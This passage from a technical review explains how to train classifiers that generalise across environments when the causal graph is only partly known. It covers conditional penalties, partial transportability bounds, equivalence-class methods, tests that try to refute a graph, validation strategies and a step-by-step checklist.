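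She may also be unsure whether the core features differ between hospitals. Kaur and colleagues prove that if these features do differ, only conditions that hold the environment fixed stay valid. An invented example shows why. Among patients with the disease, 80% of those in hospital A have a large lesion, compared with 40% in hospital B. Hospital A scans 75% of these patients on a portable machine, and hospital B scans 25%. Within each hospital, lesion size is unrelated to which machine is used.

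If the two hospitals contribute equal numbers of these patients, 70% of those scanned on a portable machine have a large lesion, compared with 50% of the others. A penalty that pools the hospitals would therefore reduce the model's reliance on the lesion, which is a core feature. A penalty that compares patients within each hospital would not, because the difference disappears there. The within-hospital penalty would also be valid if the hospitals had the same kinds of patient, so it can be used under either graph.

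This caution leaves less data in each group. With two diagnoses, two machines and five hospitals, a batch of 200 scans splits into 20 groups of about ten, instead of four groups of about 50. If each hospital owns only one type of machine, the two types can't be compared within a hospital, and the penalty stays at zero even when the model relies entirely on the machine.

Some pairs of graphs have no useful condition in common. If the core features cause the label, a confounded attribute calls for f(X) ⊥ Z and a causal one for f(X) ⊥ Z | Y. Enforcing both would be worse than guessing which is right. When the label is binary and the second condition holds,

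P(f=1 | Z=1) − P(f=1 | Z=0) = [P(f=1 | Y=1) − P(f=1 | Y=0)] × [P(Y=1 | Z=1) − P(Y=1 | Z=0)].

The first condition makes the left side zero. The last bracket is not zero, because the attribute and the label are associated, so the middle bracket must be zero. The model then predicts 1 equally often for both labels, which makes it useless.

Kaur and colleagues list one condition that can hold in both graphs, which is that the core features have the same distribution in every environment. But many spurious features satisfy it too. In Colored MNIST, about half the digits are red in both training environments, so a model that uses only colour also satisfies the condition. In their tests, training with an MMD penalty based on this condition gave 29.7% accuracy when the colours were reversed, compared with 30.9% for ordinary training and 70.4% for training with the penalty that matched the graph.

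The modeller then has to compare how much harm each of the two possible mistakes would do. In the earlier worked examples, wrongly using the marginal penalty lowered in-distribution accuracy by 22.7 points, while wrongly using the conditional one lowered it by 0.3 points, or by 3.8 when tone had the opposite effect. Two invented cases don't establish a general rule, but she can repeat the arithmetic with her own figures.

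### Bounds instead of one answer

If the graph and the data do not determine a model's accuracy in a new environment, they may still limit it to a range. Jalaldoust and colleagues use the term "partial transportability" for the problem of finding an upper limit. They start with a selection diagram, a causal graph that marks which mechanisms may differ between environments.

They define the worst-case risk of a classifier as its largest error in the target environment across all sets of structural causal models that are compatible with the diagram and the data. Each set contains one model for each training environment and one for the target. In a compatible set, every model has the arrows in the diagram, the training models reproduce the training data, and any two models share every mechanism that the diagram does not mark as different between them.

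The label with a 75% core feature and a 90% spurious feature is a simple case. Suppose only the label affects the spurious feature, and this mechanism may change in the target while everything else stays the same.

| The classifier answers 1 when | Error in training | Possible error in the target |
|---|---|---|
| The core feature is 1 | 25% | 25% |
| The spurious feature is 1 | 10% | 0% to 100% |
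| Both features are 1 | 17.5% | 12.5% to 62.5% |

The core feature has the lowest worst-case error. A selection diagram records whether a mechanism may change but not by how much. If the modeller also knew that the spurious feature would always agree with the label at least 80% of the time, its error would be at most 20%, and she should use it.

Hidden causes make the search harder, because infinitely many mechanisms could fit. For discrete variables, a finite description is enough. A binary label with one binary cause can only stay at 0, stay at 1, copy the cause or reverse it, so any mechanism can be described by the probabilities of these four responses, which may be correlated with the cause. Jalaldoust and colleagues prove that maximising the error over such probabilities gives the tightest possible bound. For larger problems, they use neural networks as the mechanisms, with shared parameters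 wherever the diagram requires a shared mechanism. They estimate the unchanged parts directly from training data and search only over the rest.

Their method for training a classifier, causal robust optimisation, uses this search repeatedly:

1. Start with any classifier.
2. Find the compatible target environment in which it has the largest error.
3. Generate data from that environment and add them to a collection.
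4. Retrain the classifier to minimise its largest error over the collection.
5. Stop when the search can no longer find a target that is noticeably worse than those collected.

With enough data and a search that always finds the maximum, the result has the lowest worst-case risk of any classifier. On Colored MNIST, the first simulated target made colour an almost perfect guide to the label, so the retrained classifier used colour. The next target reversed the colours. After training on both targets, the classifier used the digit's shape, and its worst-case error settled at about 25%, the best possible. The estimated worst-case error was 95% for ordinary training and 65% for IRM. Jalaldoust and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison is uneven because only their method had the diagram.

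The computed worst-case errors can be too low. In the earlier example with ten causes, a recorded hidden factor W and a stable effect Z, the search found a worst-case error of 90% for the classifier that uses the causes and W. Robust optimisation chose the classifier that uses Z, with a computed worst-case error of 5%. But the diagram allows W to reverse completely, which would make the first classifier wrong almost every time, and it allows targets in which Z is wrong 10% of the time. A search by gradient steps can stop short of the true maximum, so its result is not a guarantee.

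### Predicting from a class of graphs

Partial transportability still needs a complete selection diagram. Other methods start from a Markov equivalence class, the set of graphs that imply the same independences. Some tasks don't require choosing one graph from the class. The habitat, animal and background had three equivalent graphs, and the background affected the habitat in only one of them. Someone who rules out that graph can let a predictor use the habitat without deciding between the other two.

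*Counterfactual Fairness with Partially Known Causal Graph* (Zuo, Liu and colleagues, 2022) turns this into a procedure. Given an attribute that should not influence predictions, the method sorts the other features into three groups: those the attribute affects in every graph of the class, those it affects in only some, and those it affects in none. The strict version uses only the third group.

Zuo and colleagues measured the loss of accuracy on simulated data. With ten variables, the root-mean-square error was 0.62 for a model with all the features, 1.07 for a model restricted by the true graph, and 1.14 for one restricted by the class. Most of the increase came from the restriction itself, not from the incomplete graph. For larger graphs, knowing only the class raised the error by 4% to 21%. Zuo and colleagues derived the class from the true graph, so these figures don't include the effect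 of mistakes in learning it. They also assumed no hidden confounders and no selection.

The ambiguity disappears if nothing else in the graph causes the attribute, as is plausible for a pupil's sex. Each feature is then affected by the attribute either in all the graphs or in none. Zuo and colleagues used this to drop study time, going out and two measures of drinking from the records of 395 pupils. The error in predicting maths grades rose only from 3.49 to 3.51.

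Subbaswamy and Saria's *I-SPEC* (2020) extends graph surgery to equivalence classes of graphs and allows hidden confounders. The method pools data from several environments, adds a column for the environment, and learns a partial ancestral graph, a summary that draws the end of an arrow only where all the graphs in the class agree on it and puts a small circle where they differ. The modeller then chooses which changes in mechanisms to guard against. An algorithm looks for interventional distributions that have the same formula in every graph of the class and picks the one that predicts best on validation data.

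They tested this by predicting which of 24,787 intensive-care patients in three hospitals would die. They added an artificial feature, the time of laboratory tests, whose association with death reversed between hospitals 1 and 3. The learned graph allowed for changes in 12 mechanisms. One model guarded against all 12 and another against only two, the time of tests and the type of admission. All the models trained on hospital 1. The table gives the median probability that a model ranks a patient who died above one who survived:

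| Model | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, all features | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Guards against all 12 changes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Guards against two changes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

Guarding against everything performed worse than ordinary training, even in the hospital where the association had reversed. Guarding against two changes gained only one or two hundredths in the new hospitals and lost five hundredths in the original one. Subbaswamy and Saria also relied on judgement to choose those two changes, reasoning that predictions should respond to differences in physiology but not in administration. They learned the graph from all three hospitals, so the test hospitals were not entirely new.

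*A generalized back-door criterion* (2013) extends back-door adjustment to equivalence classes of graphs, and *Causal Identification under Markov Equivalence* (2018) extends identification to them more generally. When the class does not determine an effect, *Towards Bounding Causal Effects under Markov Equivalence* (2023) calculates a range for it. *Domain Adaptation by Using Causal Inference to Predict Invariant Conditional Distributions* (2017) rejects feature sets that might not transfer under the graphs the data allow. Park and Lee (2026), in *Generalizing Causal Decision-Making*, use equivalence classes and partial transportability separately, and use them to choose actions rather than make predictions. Jalaldoust and colleagues suggest combining the two for prediction but do not do so.

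### Trying to refute a graph

The usual way to test a graph is to check the independences it implies against the data. This can expose a missing arrow, since leaving out an arrow often adds an independence that the data contradict. Such checks exposed errors in the documented graph of the light tunnel that Kühne and colleagues used. They can't expose an extra arrow, because an extra arrow only removes implied independences. A graph with an arrow between every pair of variables implies no independences, so it passes every such test. The tests also can't distinguish between equivalent graphs.

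The tests can also be too strict or too lenient. *Falsifying Causal Graphs With Outlier Events* (Orchard, Faller and Janzing, 2026) compared two existing tests on simulated systems of 20 variables. One rejects any graph outside the equivalence class that an algorithm learns from the data, and it rejected nearly every graph, including the true one. The other, by Eulig and colleagues, checks whether a graph matches the independences in the data better than versions of itself with the variables shuffled. A wrong graph can easily pass this test.

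If an algorithm produced the graph, its results on different subsets of the variables should agree. *Self-Compatibility* (Faller, Vankadara and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which an algorithm infers that X causes Y when it is given one additional variable, and that Y causes X when it is given a different one, so at least one result is wrong. In the paper's experiments, learned graphs tended to have more errors when the results disagreed more.

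Disagreement shows that the data violate the algorithm's assumptions or that there is too little data. It does not show that a particular graph is wrong, because the algorithm may be right on the full set of variables and wrong on a subset. Agreement alone proves little. Faller and colleagues describe an algorithm that puts the variables in a simple order, draws every arrow that the order allows and adds a hidden confounder to every pair. Its graphs always agree but are uninformative.

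Orchard and colleagues use rare events instead, because a weak outlier rarely causes a strong one. Suppose an online shop has a fault. The database has a delay that occurs 5% of the time, and the checkout page has one that occurs 0.01% of the time. If the fault did not start at the checkout page, and only the database affects that page's delay, the probability of a jump in rarity this large is roughly 0.0001/0.05, or 0.2%. Across 19 such variables, the chance of at least one jump this large is about 4%, still low enough to reject the graph at the usual 5% level.

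Because the fault acts like an intervention, a single event can expose a reversed arrow that no independence test would find. The tests can detect two kinds of error among the variables that the fault reaches. In the first, the graph gives a variable no causes, or only causes that the fault did not reach. In the second, it gives a variable one of its own effects as a cause. Variables that the fault does not reach behave as usual, so wrong arrows among them are hard to detect. The user must know where the fault started, or at least the maximum number of places where it could have started. The simplest version, used in the example, also assumes that no two variables are connected by more than one path.

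Engineers often use a cloud application's map of which service calls which, with the arrows reversed, as its causal graph. On data from one such application, the outlier tests rejected this graph for almost every fault under heavy traffic, though it passed the test of being better than random. On measurements from a physical light device with a trusted graph, the tests rejected the graph no more often than expected by chance.

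Several graphs may pass all these tests, which matters only if they predict different results for an intervention someone cares about. In *Certifying Interventional Agreement Among Observationally Equivalent Causal Models*, Khanzadeh, Platnick and colleagues (2026) start with a list of candidate models that fit the data. They find an intervention for which the models predict different results, carry it out on the real system and delete the models that predicted wrongly. They repeat this until no intervention within a chosen limit separates the remaining models. If the original list included the true model, every remaining model then correctly predicts the result of every intervention within that limit.

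They applied this to image classifiers trained on pictures of three digits, in which ink colour went along with digit size. The classifiers made no errors on held-out pictures. But when the researchers edited single digits, the classifiers disagreed with labels based on shape 26% of the time, as a classifier that read only colour would. More pictures of the same kind could not have shown this, because they never contain the mismatched combinations. An average of 13.6 edits per image was enough to certify what a classifier was using.

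The certificate can fail without warning if the true model is not among the candidates. In one test, the network bypassed a component that all the candidates relied on. Twenty further random interventions exposed 69% of the resulting false certificates, so a developer should hold some interventions back as a check. The method also works only where developers can intervene, which is easy with a classifier's inputs but not with hospital patients.

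### Choosing by validation

A developer who can't settle on a graph can train a model for each candidate and see which works best, but the result depends on the validation data. New cases from the training distribution contain the same spurious association, so a model that uses it scores better on them. In the example with ten causes, the classifier that used W would score higher than the one that used Z on any validation set from the training environments, although the second was far more accurate in the target. For the same reason, tuning the penalty strength on in-distribution data tends to give a value close to zero.

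Holding out a whole environment helps only if the association differs enough there. In the two training environments of Colored MNIST, colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time, while shape agrees 75% of the time in both. A model that follows colour therefore scores higher than one that follows shape, whichever environment the developer holds out. If colour agreed with the label only 50% of the time in a third environment, the colour model would average 73% across the three, barely below the shape model's 75%, but its worst result would be 50%. Comparing the worst results separates the two models far more clearly than comparing averages.

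A few labelled cases from the target can be more useful than many from the training environments. If the spurious association reverses in the target, a model using the spurious feature might be right 10% of the time and one using the core feature 75% of the time. Ten labelled cases would then favour the core model about 99.9% of the time. If the two models are instead right 80% and 75% of the time, respectively, it takes nearly 400 cases to pick the better one with 95% confidence, but picking the wrong one lowers accuracy by only five percentage points.

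Labels from the target also make the spurious feature usable again, though only for that target. If the feature agrees with the label 10% of the time, a model that predicts the opposite of the feature is 90% accurate. A hundred labelled cases are enough to estimate the rate of agreement to within about six percentage points.

The number of candidates should stay small. If 20 models were each 75% accurate and made unrelated mistakes, the best would score about 86% on a sample of 50 cases by luck alone.

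### A sequence of checks

A practitioner with a partly known graph could proceed as follows:

1. Write down each plausible way in which the suspect attribute became associated with the label. Draw doubtful arrows in. When Michiels and colleagues corrupted graphs on purpose, added arrows did much less damage than removed or reversed ones.
2. Test the independences that each graph implies, starting near the label and the attribute, and drop the graphs that fail. If there are records of faults or other sudden changes, use them to test the directions of arrows.
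3. If one penalty suits all the remaining graphs, use it, and compare cases within environments where the data allow. On the toy photographs of Kaur and colleagues, comparing within environments added nearly six points of accuracy.
4. If the graphs call for different penalties, train one model for each. Include an ordinary model with all the features, since Nastl and Hardt found nothing more accurate in 16 tabular tasks.
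5. Edit the attribute in some inputs and count how many predictions change. The classifiers of Khanzadeh and colleagues had no errors on held-out images, and only edits revealed the problem.
6. Choose between the models on labelled cases from the target. Without any, use the held-out environment in which the association differs most from training.
7. If neither is available and the variables are few enough to draw, calculate each model's worst-case error under every remaining graph. Where the answer is unacceptable, find out which arrow or changing mechanism is responsible, and collect data on that before deploying the model.
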